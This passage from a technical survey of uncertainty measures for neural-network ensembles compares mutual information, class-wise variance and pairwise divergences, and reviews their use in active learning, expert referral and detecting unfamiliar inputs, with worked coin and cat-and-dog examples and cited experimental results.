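$$\underbrace{\sum_c \bar p(c)\big(1-\bar p(c)\big)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sum_c p_m(c)\big(1-p_m(c)\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sum_c\big(p_m(c)-\bar p(c)\big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

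The epistemic term depends only on the distances between members, so shifting a belief doesn't change it and the last axiom holds. The other objections still apply, because the total is a function of the average alone and the epistemic term is lower for the uniform belief about a coin (0.167) than for the split one (0.5).

The price of ignoring location is that disagreement about rare classes almost disappears. The variance of a probability with mean $\mu$ is at most $\mu(1-\mu)$. If one member in a hundred is certain that a scan shows a dangerous disease and the others are certain that it doesn't, the variance for that class is 0.0099, which is as high as it can go. *Not Just How Much, But Where* therefore divides each class's variance by twice its mean:

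$$C_c=\frac{\operatorname{Var}[p(c)]}{2\,\bar p(c)}$$

The sum of these terms approximates mutual information when the members' probabilities are close together. For the dangerous disease, $C_c$ is 0.495, so the score now detects the class. But the approximation fails here, because the terms for the two outcomes add up to 0.5 while the true mutual information is 0.056. To check for this, the paper measures how lopsided the members' probabilities are and advises caution when the result exceeds 0.3. In this case it is about 33. The score may still be useful for flagging a rare class, but it no longer gives that class's share of the mutual information.

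Entropy and class-wise variance ignore any order among the classes. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, object to this for ordered classes such as credit ratings and disease grades. One remedy they discuss is to number the grades and use ordinary variance. This distinguishes the two ensembles described earlier, which grade a disease from 0 to 3 and have the same total entropy and mutual information. The total variance is 1.25 for both. Disagreement between members accounts for 1 of this in the ensemble whose members disagree about whether the disease is mild or severe, but only 0.25 in the ensemble whose members each split their probability between grades two steps apart. Haas and Hüllermeier note that numbering has a drawback, since it treats all neighbouring grades as equally far apart.

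### Comparing members with each other

A different group of proposals keeps the logarithms and changes what is compared with what. Mutual information is the members' average divergence from their mean. Malinin suggested in 2019 comparing every member with every other, and Schweighofer and colleagues took this up in 2023:

$$K=\frac1{M^2}\sum_m\sum_{n} \sum_c p_m(c)\ln\frac{p_m(c)}{p_n(c)}$$

Adding the average entropy to the disagreement gives a new total that changes when the members' predictions spread out, so it is one of the few proposals to meet Proposition 1. When all five members predict 0.6, the total is 0.673, as before. When three predict 0.9 and two predict 0.15, it rises to 1.072, of which 0.708 is disagreement. When three predict 1 and two predict 0, it is infinite.

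Sale and colleagues object in their 2023 paper that a measure without an upper limit is hard to interpret. The new pairwise total also overstates the uncertainty of a system that averages its members' predictions. It is the expected log loss from announcing the prediction of one randomly chosen member when another is right, so it suits a system that deploys one member at random. Announcing the ensemble's average prediction would do better, with an expected loss equal to the ordinary total.

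Reverse mutual information, from Malinin and Gales, swaps the two arguments and takes the divergence of the mean from each member. It equals the pairwise measure minus ordinary mutual information, so it also becomes infinite when one member gives zero probability to a class that another gives positive probability. Kotelevskii and colleagues add versions that replace the mean with the normalised geometric mean, which results from averaging raw scores. Alamri and colleagues show that some of these alternatives contain an extra term, the divergence between the two kinds of mean. In their example, with one member at (1/2, 1/2, 0) and another at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), this term is infinite, and so are the pairwise and reverse measures, although the two members do not disagree strongly and their mutual information is only 0.132 nats.

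Sale and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance between whole beliefs. They define a belief's epistemic uncertainty as the least work needed to move all its weight onto a single probability vector, where work is weight times distance moved. For coins, if distance is the difference in bias, this uncertainty is the belief's average distance from its centre, which is 0.25 for the uniform belief and 0.5 for the split belief.

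| Measure of disagreement | Uniform belief | Even split between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| Class-wise variance | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise divergence | 0.5 | infinite |
| Reverse mutual information | 0.307 | infinite |
| Distance to a single vector | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The scales differ, but the order is the same in every row. Treating the uniform belief as the state of greatest ignorance requires more than giving up strict spreading. The distance measure satisfies only the weak version, since it stays at 0.3 when an even split between 0.2 and 0.8 is spread to 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, yet it is still higher for the split between 0 and 1 than for the uniform belief.

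There is a similar tension between the axioms in regression. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) builds its measures from the smallest regions that hold a chosen share of the probability. Its epistemic measure satisfies the weak spreading axiom, but some mean-preserving spreads lower its measure of total uncertainty.

### Deriving the measure from a loss

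Mutual information and class-wise variance are two cases of one construction. Let $h(p)$ be the expected loss of the best action under prediction $p$, as in the decision-based definition of uncertainty. The loss that knowledge of the true probabilities would save is

$$h(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_m h(p_m)$$

Log loss gives mutual information, and squared loss on each class gives class-wise variance. Sale and colleagues build their framework this way, and *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* does the same for any proper loss. A loss is proper if predicting the true probabilities minimises its expected value.

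The formula also works for ordinary decisions. Suppose John has his five websites, and treatment means a loss of 3 while the disease means a loss of 10. He takes the treatment and loses 3. If he could first find out which website was right, he would wait if it was one of the three that put his risk at 25%, 27% and 25%, and his average loss would fall to 2.74. Finding out is therefore worth 0.26 to him. If treatment meant a loss of only 2, he would take it whichever website was right, so finding out would be worth nothing, though the mutual information would still be 0.035 nats.

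Because $h$ is a minimum of straight lines, it is concave, so no measure of this form can fall when beliefs spread out. With a strictly proper loss, the measure must rise, so the uniform belief cannot be the maximum. The total $h(\bar p)$ depends only on the average $\bar p$, whatever the loss. Changing the loss can therefore answer the objection about shifts, but it cannot avoid Propositions 1 and 2.

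Alamri and colleagues draw the conclusion that the axioms are really choices of loss in disguise. They prove that disagreement is unaffected by shifts exactly when the loss is quadratic, so anyone who insists on that axiom has chosen squared error. They also show how far the choice can matter. For two classes, if every member's probability lies between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, and $V$ is the variance of those probabilities, then

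$$2V\le I\le\frac{V}{2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$$

For the members at 0.9 and 0.15, $V$ is 0.135 and $\varepsilon$ can be 0.1, so mutual information must lie between 0.27 and 0.75, and its actual value is 0.309. The bounds are tight when predictions stay near 0.5 and loosen as predictions approach 0 or 1.

Their own proposal starts from what they call subjective risk. The model generates labels from its predictions, and the true probabilities $p^*$ are scored on those labels. Under log loss the average over members is

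$$-\sum_c\bar p(c)\ln p^*(c)=\underbrace{\sum_c\bar p(c)\ln\frac{\bar p(c)}{p^*(c)}}_{\text{grounding}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy}}$$

Grounding is the divergence of the average prediction from the true probabilities, and it cannot be calculated from the members' predictions alone. Suppose all five members give "dog" a probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.2. Disagreement is then zero, the average entropy is 0.325 nats, and grounding is 1.146 nats. Neither disagreement nor average entropy, the two terms of the usual split, shows that the prediction is badly wrong.

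This argument is a valuable warning but a weaker justification of mutual information, because it depends largely on the direction of scoring. The usual log loss scores the model on real labels, and its expected value is the entropy of those labels plus a divergence, neither of which is a term in the usual decomposition of total uncertainty. However, Alamri and colleagues don't claim that mutual information is epistemic. They hold that one can call uncertainty reducible only after saying what would reduce it, whether data, computation or a larger model. In an experiment with a known curved boundary between two classes, networks with one or two hidden units remained more uncertain than the true label probabilities warranted, even with 20,000 training examples. Under the usual interpretation, this excess would have counted as noise because more data had not removed it, but it vanished in wider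 networks.

Practitioners have to choose which measure to use, and the software package *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) offers entropy-, variance- and distance-based options. Mutual information is a reasonable default when predictions are judged by log loss, one label at a time, but using it in other settings needs justification.

### What two numbers leave out

Even with the right measure, total uncertainty and a disagreement score do not determine how an ensemble's members differ. Suppose nine of ten members agree, giving "dog" a probability of 5/9 (about 0.556), and the tenth gives it 0. In another ensemble, the members split evenly, with five giving 0.691 and five giving 0.309. Both ensembles average 0.5, so they have the same total uncertainty, and both have a mutual information of 0.075 nats.

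If someone now labels the photograph, and Bayes' rule reweights the members before a second person labels it, the two ensembles behave differently:

| | Nine at 0.556, one at 0 | Five at 0.691, five at 0.309 |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Mutual information | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Mutual information after a "dog" label | 0 | 0.064 |
| Mutual information after a "cat" label | 0.137 | 0.064 |
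| Error rate if one first learned which member is right | 40% | 31% |

In the first ensemble, a "dog" label rules out the dissenter and so removes all disagreement, while a "cat" label nearly doubles it. In the second, either label leaves most of the disagreement. The last row matters most to someone who has to name the animal and could pay to find out which member is right. Without that information, the error rate is 50% for both ensembles. Having it lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points for the first ensemble and 19 for the second.

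Class-wise variance does differ between these two ensembles, at 0.056 and 0.073, but other pairs of ensembles have the same variance and different mutual information. With two classes, an ensemble of ten members produces ten probabilities, which no two summary numbers can fully describe.

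## What experiments on labelling, referral and unfamiliar inputs show

Measuring disagreement is useful in practice only if decisions based on it turn out better than decisions based on total uncertainty. This depends on the task, and often on how much label noise the data contain.

### Referring inputs to an expert

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier can refer a photograph to an expert at a loss of 0.1, and a wrong answer has a loss of 1. The average prediction is 50/50 both for the blurred photograph, where the ensemble members agree, and for the unfamiliar breed, where they disagree. The expert knows every breed, so she is always right about the unfamiliar one. The blurred photograph gives her no more information than it gives the ensemble, so she is wrong about it half the time.

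| Policy | Blurred photograph | Unfamiliar breed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Refer both | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Refer only the blurred photograph | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Refer only the unfamiliar breed | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

A rule that uses only total uncertainty has to treat the two photographs alike, so its best option is to refer both, for a loss of 0.35. A rule that refers inputs with high disagreement lowers the loss to 0.30. The gap is wider if the expert has time for only one photograph, because the rule based on total uncertainty must then pick one at random, for an average loss of 0.425.

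More generally, suppose the expert knows which member is right but cannot remove the noise that this member predicts. Referral at a cost of $r$ is then worthwhile when

$$\frac1M\sum_m \max_c p_m(c)-\max_c\bar p(c)>r$$

The left-hand side is the expected fall in the error rate. For the three five-member ensembles with an average of 0.6, this fall is 0 when all five members predict 0.6, 0.28 when three predict 0.9 and two predict 0.15, and 0.4 when three predict 1 and two predict 0. If a referral is worthwhile only when the fall exceeds 0.1, only the last two cases are worth referring. The fall is zero whenever all members favour the same class, even if their mutual information is positive, so a threshold on mutual information can lead to referrals that could not change the answer.

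This depends on what the expert can do. If she could identify the animal in a fraction $q$ of blurred photographs, the average loss from referring one would be $0.1+0.5(1-q)$, which is less than 0.5 when $q$ exceeds 0.2. An expert who could examine the animal itself would always be right, so referring either photograph would give a loss of only 0.1, and the system would need only the top averaged probability. A developer should therefore measure how often the experts are right on each kind of input before choosing a rule.

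Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, argue that disagreement about unlikely classes is irrelevant to whether a system should trust a prediction or refer it to an expert. Their score compares the gap between the two most probable classes with how much the ensemble members vary on those two classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the score ranked images almost exactly as mutual information did, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the correlation fell to 0.59 for an ensemble of 100 output layers on one shared network. When there are many classes, the choice of disagreement measure can therefore change which inputs an expert sees. But Gillis and colleagues judged the scores by their agreement with one another and by how far each concentrates uncertainty on a few images. These tests don't use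 the true labels, so they can't show that referring those images would prevent more errors.

### How BALD and maximum entropy choose labels

In active learning, a developer has a large pool of unlabelled inputs and can afford to label only some of them. The developer trains a model on a small labelled set, scores every unlabelled input, buys labels for the highest-scoring ones, retrains the model, and repeats. BALD uses mutual information as the score, and maximum entropy sampling uses total uncertainty.

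Two coins illustrate why the total can waste the budget. Coin A has landed heads 99 times and tails 99 times. Coin B has landed heads on its only toss. Starting from a uniform belief about each coin's bias, the scores are:

| Coin | Total uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| A, 198 tosses | 0.693 | 0.0025 |
| B, one toss | 0.637 | 0.137 |

Maximum entropy sampling selects coin A, although there is almost nothing left to learn about it. The result of the toss hardly changes the belief, so the rule selects coin A again. Even 20 heads in a row would only lower coin A's total uncertainty to 0.689, so with a budget of 20 tosses, the rule never selects coin B. BALD selects coin B for all 20. In a pool of photographs, the blurred ones are like coin A because their total uncertainty stays high however many of them the developer labels.

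Gal, Islam and Ghahramani applied BALD to images in 2017. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* cites their work and that of Houlsby and colleagues as evidence that BALD is useful in practice. The size of its advantage depends on what is in the unlabelled pool.

### Labelling digits

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) compared the two rules on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They started with 20 labelled digits and added five labels at a time, retraining after each addition, until they reached 300. They tested an ensemble of three networks, a single network, and their own method, which also uses one network and scores an input by how rare its internal features are among the training data.

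| Rule for choosing labels | Labels needed for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 245 |
| Total uncertainty of the ensemble | 185 |
| Rarity of features | 160 |
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 155 |

Replacing the single network with an ensemble reduced the number of labels needed by 60, and replacing total uncertainty with mutual information reduced it by another 30. MNIST contains few ambiguous digits, so there was little noise to make total uncertainty misleading.

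To test the rules on noisier data, Mukhoti and colleagues built Ambiguous-MNIST. They used a generative network to blend pairs of digits into images that could plausibly be either digit, then sampled each image's labels from the probabilities assigned by an ensemble of existing classifiers. According to the description on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the training set has 6,000 distinct images with ten labels each. The label noise is visible only when an image has more than one label. Dirty-MNIST combines these images with an equal number of ordinary digits.

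The labelling test used a much worse pool, with 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Random selection would find an ordinary digit about once in 61 attempts. Choosing by the entropy of a single network's predictions never raised accuracy above about 50%, while choosing by rarity of features reached 70% with 240 labels. Choosing by the ensemble's mutual information also worked well, but choosing by its total uncertainty fell behind, and the gap widened as the training set grew.

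This is good evidence that label noise harms the choice of images by entropy, but the design favours mutual information. To remove meaningless shapes, the researchers discarded ambiguous images on which their classifiers' mutual information was high, so an ensemble had already shown little disagreement about the images that remained. They trained new networks for the experiments, but similar networks probably agree about many of the same images. The pool was also 98% ambiguous, and few real pools are.

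Repeated images create another difficulty because BALD scores each input separately. If two nearly identical inputs both have high scores, it may select both for labelling in the same batch. The second label may then add little, just as a second toss adds nothing when a coin always lands the same way. Valuing a batch correctly requires a joint prediction for all its labels. Discarding near-duplicates is sensible in ordinary use, but it could give a rule an unfair advantage on this dataset. According to the package's page on PyPI, the main repository for Python software, the dataset prevents this by adding slight random noise to every image by default.

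### Labelling beyond digits

Results on photographs are mixed. Linander and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty did not necessarily improve the choice of inputs to label. In one, choosing by epistemic uncertainty worked better on problems with few input dimensions, but another found no such advantage in computer vision. Linander and colleagues propose a rule that estimates the model's accuracy at each combination of total uncertainty and mutual information, then selects the inputs with the lowest expected accuracy for labelling. They report that it did better than the common rules that use only one measure. But label noise can also lower accuracy, so on a pool like the ambiguous digits this rule would probably waste labels, just as choosing by total uncertainty does.

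The 2026 experiments by Guilhoto and colleagues used simulated regression problems to compare rules for choosing which inputs to label. One rule, Core-Set, picks inputs that lie far apart in the network's internal features, so that the labels cover the whole pool, and doesn't use uncertainty. On the chain of particles with two wells, their lower bound on mutual information had clearly the lowest test loss, at 71 against 304 for Core-Set. On the other two problems, Core-Set did as well as the bound. With 16 outputs and a budget of 1,100 labels, the test losses were 30.6 for Core-Set and 31.1 for the bound, a difference within the variation between runs. On the problem that imitated the phases of a three-part alloy, both rules had a loss of 1.99 with 550 labels, compared with 2.06 for the variance of the members' means and 2.21 for random choice.

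Guilhoto and colleagues attribute Core-Set's good results to the inputs. In both problems where it did well, the regions that were hard to predict could be located from the inputs alone, which was not possible in the chain of particles. They did not test total entropy, so the experiments support mutual information over variance and random choice but do not show how it compares with total entropy. The results also show why a comparison of uncertainty scores should include a rule that spreads labels out and ignores uncertainty.

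### Why a poor estimator can choose good labels

Bickford Smith and colleagues point out a puzzle about BALD's success. Many people interpret mutual information as how far total uncertainty would fall if the model had unlimited data. The true fall is the current total minus the entropy that would remain, which nobody knows in advance. BALD in effect estimates that remainder by the members' average entropy.

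Mutual information can be a very inaccurate estimate of how far total uncertainty will fall. Under a uniform belief about a coin's bias, total uncertainty is 0.693 nats and mutual information is 0.193. If the coin is fair, the total will end up where it started, so the true fall is zero. If the coin always lands the same way, the true fall is 0.693. The estimate of 0.193 is correct as an average over the biases the belief allows, but it may be far from correct for a particular coin.

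The total can also be used as the estimate, which assumes that no noise will remain. Under the uniform belief, mutual information is off from the true fall by the gap between 0.5 nats and the coin's real entropy, while the total is off by the real entropy itself. The total is therefore the better estimate when the coin's real entropy is below 0.25 nats, which means the coin lands the same way more than about 93% of the time. Labels in many image collections are at least that predictable. Bickford Smith and colleagues examined two earlier sets of results in which the total would apparently have been a more accurate estimate than mutual information.

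In their active-learning comparisons, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD led to better predictions than total uncertainty did, although BALD tended to estimate this long-run fall less accurately. This suggests that BALD did not choose good labels because it estimated the fall well.

They suggest that BALD is useful because it approximates something else, namely how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. The coin shows the difference. After one head from a coin that is in fact fair, the belief is Beta(2, 1), and there are three relevant figures:

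| Quantity | Nats |
|---|---|
| Mutual information, the BALD score | 0.137 |
| True expected gain in knowledge of the bias from one more toss | 0.085 |
| True fall in total uncertainty after unlimited tosses | −0.057 |

The last figure is negative because the total will rise from 0.637 to 0.693 as the observer learns that the coin is fair. As an estimate, the BALD score is off by 0.05 for the short-run gain and by 0.19 for the long-run fall. Bickford Smith and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a fair coin and with draws from a bell curve. Both errors shrank as the number of observations rose from 1 to 1,000. Active learning collects a few labels and then retrains the model, so the short-run gain is more relevant.

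They don't claim that this holds in general. Their simulations used models that could represent the truth exactly and could be updated exactly by Bayes' rule, and a retrained neural network satisfies neither condition. The score also depends on labels simulated by the model, so if the model is badly wrong, the score will be a poor estimate of what the model can learn.

Labels that are informative about a model's parameters may not improve the predictions that matter. A pool of animal photographs may include species that the classifier will never be used on, and BALD will still select them if their labels are informative about the parameters. Bickford Smith and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which choosing labels for their expected effect on the predictions of interest could be more effective. As a general target, they recommend the expected reduction in the final decision's loss after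 a stated number of new labels. Calculating this requires a loss, a training method and a plan for collecting data. In practice, it also requires simulating the new labels and approximating the retraining.

A simpler explanation may be that choosing labels requires ranking the candidates well, and an estimator can have a small average error but rank the top candidates badly. Suppose a pool has 95 clean inputs and 5 noisy ones. Each clean input has a total uncertainty of 0.4 nats, all of which more data would remove, and a mutual information of 0.2. Each noisy input has a total of 0.69, none of which more data would remove, and a mutual information of zero. As an estimate of the uncertainty that more data would remove, the total has a mean squared error of 0.024, compared with 0.038 for mutual information. But the total ranks all five noisy inputs first, because its only errors are on those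 inputs, while mutual information ranks them last. This would produce the pattern that puzzled Bickford Smith and colleagues, though the example doesn't test whether it happened in their experiments.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on digits still has to output a digit when given a picture of a shoe. Many systems try to catch such inputs by flagging those with high uncertainty. Total uncertainty often works as well as disagreement for this purpose, even though disagreement should be the better signal because the model has learned little about unfamiliar inputs.

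Mukhoti and colleagues tested both on ensembles of five networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and three for ImageNet. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, which would be 50% with guessing.

| Training images | Foreign images | Total uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 97.7 | 97.2 |
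| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 92.1 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 60.3 | 62.4 |

The ImageNet row is for one type of network, and mutual information also scored higher on the other two types, by about 2 and 4 points. Across 28 comparisons, which include further network types on CIFAR, the total scored higher in 15 and mutual information in 13, usually by less than a point. These results give no general reason to prefer either measure.

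Mukhoti and colleagues explain why total uncertainty succeeds at detecting unfamiliar images. If one of the two kinds of uncertainty is known to be low, the total is a good measure of the other. Standard image collections contain few ambiguous pictures, so nearly every familiar image has a low total, and a high total indicates an unfamiliar one. The total can even work better than mutual information. If all the ensemble members give every class a similar probability on an unfamiliar image, they agree with one another, so mutual information is low while the total is high.

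The explanation implies that the total should fail when many familiar images are ambiguous. Dirty-MNIST provides a test, with pictures of clothing from a collection called Fashion-MNIST as the foreign images. For three types of network, each used singly, the AUROC was:

| Network | Entropy of the prediction | Rarity of features |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.2 | 71.4 |
| VGG-16 | 84.0 | 89.0 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 83.0 | 99.9 |

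Half of the familiar test images are ambiguous digits. If entropy always ranked clothing above ordinary digits, but separated clothing from ambiguous digits no better than chance, its AUROC would be 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75%. The actual scores are somewhat higher, perhaps because some of the blended digits are only slightly ambiguous, but entropy still does not separate the rest from clothing.

The rarity score works well only with the ResNet. Spectral normalisation limits how much a network can stretch differences between inputs, and the ResNet's shortcut connections help keep different inputs apart. Without such constraints, a network may map a shoe to the same internal features as a digit. On ImageNet, the rarity score reached 71% and 73% for two networks with shortcut connections, well above either ensemble score, but only 54% for VGG-16, which has none. A direct measure of how unusual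 an input is can therefore recognise unfamiliar inputs better than either total uncertainty or mutual information, but its performance depends heavily on the network.

These Dirty-MNIST scores come from single networks, so they don't show how total uncertainty differs from mutual information. In a small example that does, an ensemble of five networks was trained on points on a line, with two regions where both labels occurred and a gap in the middle with no training data. Total uncertainty was high in the ambiguous regions and in the gap, while mutual information was high only in the gap.

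Mukhoti and colleagues also prove that a single network's entropy is not a reliable substitute for ensemble disagreement. If two inputs have the same total uncertainty but the ensemble disagrees more about one of them, the members' average entropy must be lower on that input, so at least one member must be more confident about it than about the other. The unfamiliar breed is the extreme case, because every member is completely certain of its answer. Someone who trained only one of these networks would see an entropy of zero for the unfamiliar breed and 0.693 for the blurred photograph, and would conclude that the breed was the safer prediction.

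### Predicting which answers are wrong

For predicting errors, theory favours the average prediction, which already determines the error rate of the best guess if its probabilities are correct.

Mutual information can be higher for inputs that a model is much more likely to classify correctly. Suppose every member of an ensemble gives one photograph a probability of 0.6 for "dog", while for a second photograph, half the members give 0.9 and half give 0.99. The error rates are 40% and 5.5%, but the mutual information is zero for the first photograph and 0.022 nats for the second. A system that sent the photographs with the highest mutual information for checking would therefore choose the second.

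Linander and colleagues cite work on medical images in which measuring the parts of total uncertainty separately did not seem to improve precision over using the total. Their own results on noisy photographs were mixed. Accuracy mainly followed total uncertainty in fully connected networks and mutual information in attention-based ones, and was related about equally to both in convolutional networks.

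The attention-based result does not contradict the theory, which assumes that the averaged probabilities are correct. Those probabilities may well be wrong on corrupted images, and disagreement can then indicate which images are affected. With ten classes, two predictions can also have the same entropy but different error rates, so some of the difference may disappear if top probability is used instead of entropy. A developer can check both explanations by testing whether mutual information still predicts errors among inputs with the same top probability, using labelled data similar to the inputs expected in use.

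## Whether disagreement between trained networks tracks ignorance

The contrast between the blurred photograph and the unfamiliar breed depends on ensemble members disagreeing where the training data are insufficient to determine the prediction and agreeing elsewhere. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Each network minimises its own loss on the same data, and how much their predictions differ depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the length of training, as well as on how tightly the data constrain those predictions.

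### Estimates that rise and fall together

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether average entropy and mutual information measure different things. They fine-tuned pretrained image networks on ImageNet-1k using twelve methods that yield a spread of predictions for each image, including ensembles, dropout and several approximations to a Bayesian posterior. For each method, they ranked the test images by each estimate and compared the rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve methods. A system that referred the highest-scoring images to an expert would often choose much the same images with either estimate.

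Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is unavoidable, because ImageNet has relatively few training examples of the kinds of image that people find ambiguous. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated how much by correlating human annotators' disagreement about each image with the models' epistemic estimates, and got at most 0.45. They also found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary single network's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training data. So it is possible to separate the two kinds on ImageNet, but they had tuned the Mahalanobis score to detect image corruption of one severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next level.

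Using separate methods for the two estimates does not guarantee that they will vary independently. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) did this and still found typically high correlations between them, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for one model.

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that a high correlation doesn't prove failure. If the noisy images in a dataset are also the unfamiliar ones, correct estimates of noise and ignorance must be correlated. They therefore changed one at a time. Training on less data should increase ignorance and leave noise alone, while randomly swapping labels should do the reverse. They then correlated each estimate with the resulting loss of accuracy. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k, the correlations, ignoring their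 sign, were:

| Estimate | Changing the amount of data | Changing the label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Average entropy | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Mutual information passes both tests. Average entropy fails one, because it should not depend on the amount of data but usually rose on CIFAR-10 as the training set grew. This failure may not be caused by the networks, since average entropy also rose with more tosses of the coin of unknown bias. Even a perfect Bayesian would therefore fail this test.

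These results are compatible with the high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found. De Jong and colleagues averaged each estimate over a whole test set, and they acknowledge that good separation on average doesn't guarantee good separation for individual inputs. Mutual information can rise on average when data are scarce and still rank the images within one dataset in almost the same order as average entropy does, and referral and labelling depend on that ranking.

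Pretraining makes the two kinds of uncertainty harder to separate. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on CIFAR-10 from the same pretrained weights, the networks hardly disagreed, and the correlation of mutual information with label noise rose from 0.31 to over 0.9. Pretraining may explain some of the overlap that Mucsányi and colleagues found on ImageNet, where they also used pretrained networks, but not the overlap they found on CIFAR-10, where de Jong and colleagues say the networks were trained from scratch.

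*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) proposes a more direct remedy, which is to train the two estimates on separate sets of parameters. One is trained to predict the model's prediction error, and the other to predict persistent ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks, this substantially reduced the correlation between the estimates without making predictions worse. The method requires some record of which labels are ambiguous, such as several annotators' answers, which most datasets lack.

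### Why larger networks disagree less

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts from a simple fact about averages. Suppose that a trained network gives "dog" a probability of either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal chances, depending on its random starting weights. If we put many such networks into groups and count each group's average as one member, the expected split is:

| Networks in each group | Total uncertainty | Average entropy | Mutual information |
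|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.652 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

Averaging the networks' predictions within groups adds no information. It moves the networks' disagreement inside each group, where it counts as noise. As the groups grow, their averages converge on the same prediction and the mutual information between groups goes to zero.

Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 first into single networks, then into 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. On unfamiliar pictures of house numbers, mutual information, which measures disagreement between the groups, shrank as the groups grew, and it became somewhat worse at telling these pictures from familiar ones. The number of groups also fell, which by itself lowers the estimate. But disagreement still vanished in a small regression example where Kirsch kept ten groups and raised their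 size from 1 to 64.

Kirsch hypothesises that a large network is already an ensemble. Its layers add up the outputs of many units, so a wide network may average many different sub-networks internally, and an ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. In ten-member ensembles trained on handwritten digits, widening the networks reduced mutual information on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then searched a single very wide network for ten different subsets of its weights that each still classified digits well. These ten sub-networks had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the same width.

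This shows that one wide network can contain varied sub-networks, but Kirsch acknowledges that it does not show that averaging over them makes wide networks agree. It is also uncertain how much the lower disagreement matters in practice. Wider networks were slightly better at distinguishing clothing from digits, even though their mutual information was lower on both. If disagreement shrinks by the same proportion on every input, the inputs keep their ranking, but a fixed threshold for referring them to an expert will stop working.

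Low disagreement may also have causes other than width. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports very low disagreement among ensemble members in standard networks for graph data, such as molecules or social networks. The members computed nearly the same function despite having different weights.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that good training can remove disagreement between networks while their ignorance remains. For example, suppose one coin is fair and a second lands on one side 90% of the time, but nobody knows which side. A network sees any number of tosses of the first coin and has to predict the second. Over many such problems, the best prediction it can learn is 50/50. Every member of an ensemble learns this, so their mutual information is near zero. The true value is 0.368 nats, because knowing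 which side the second coin favours would reduce the uncertainty from 0.693 to 0.325 nats. In Young's experiment, the mutual information of eight networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end.

The agreement looks exactly like label noise, and checking the predictions against outcomes would reveal no error, since the second coin does land heads half the time across problems. But a developer who took it for noise would miss that a few tosses of the second coin would remove most of the uncertainty about it, while no number of further tosses of the first coin would help.

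Disagreement can also be too high. Young considers linear models with more weights than training examples. The data leave some combinations of weights undetermined, and training leaves these at their random starting values. The variance between members at a new input is then proportional to the square of the scale of the starting weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the variance even though the data are the same. Deep networks are not linear, and developers rarely train them to either of these extremes, but both results show that disagreement depends on choices unrelated to how informative the data are.

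### What a few members can show

Some of the shrinkage occurs because mutual information can't exceed $\ln M$ for an ensemble of $M$ members, or $\ln C$ if the number of classes $C$ is smaller. Five networks trained on a thousand classes can therefore show at most 1.609 nats of disagreement, although their total uncertainty can reach 6.908 nats.

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, find a tighter limit for confident predictions. Take two members and two classes. One member is certain of "dog", and the other gives "cat" a probability of $s$. The average probability of "cat" is $s/2$. Writing $h(s)$ for the entropy of a coin with bias $s$,

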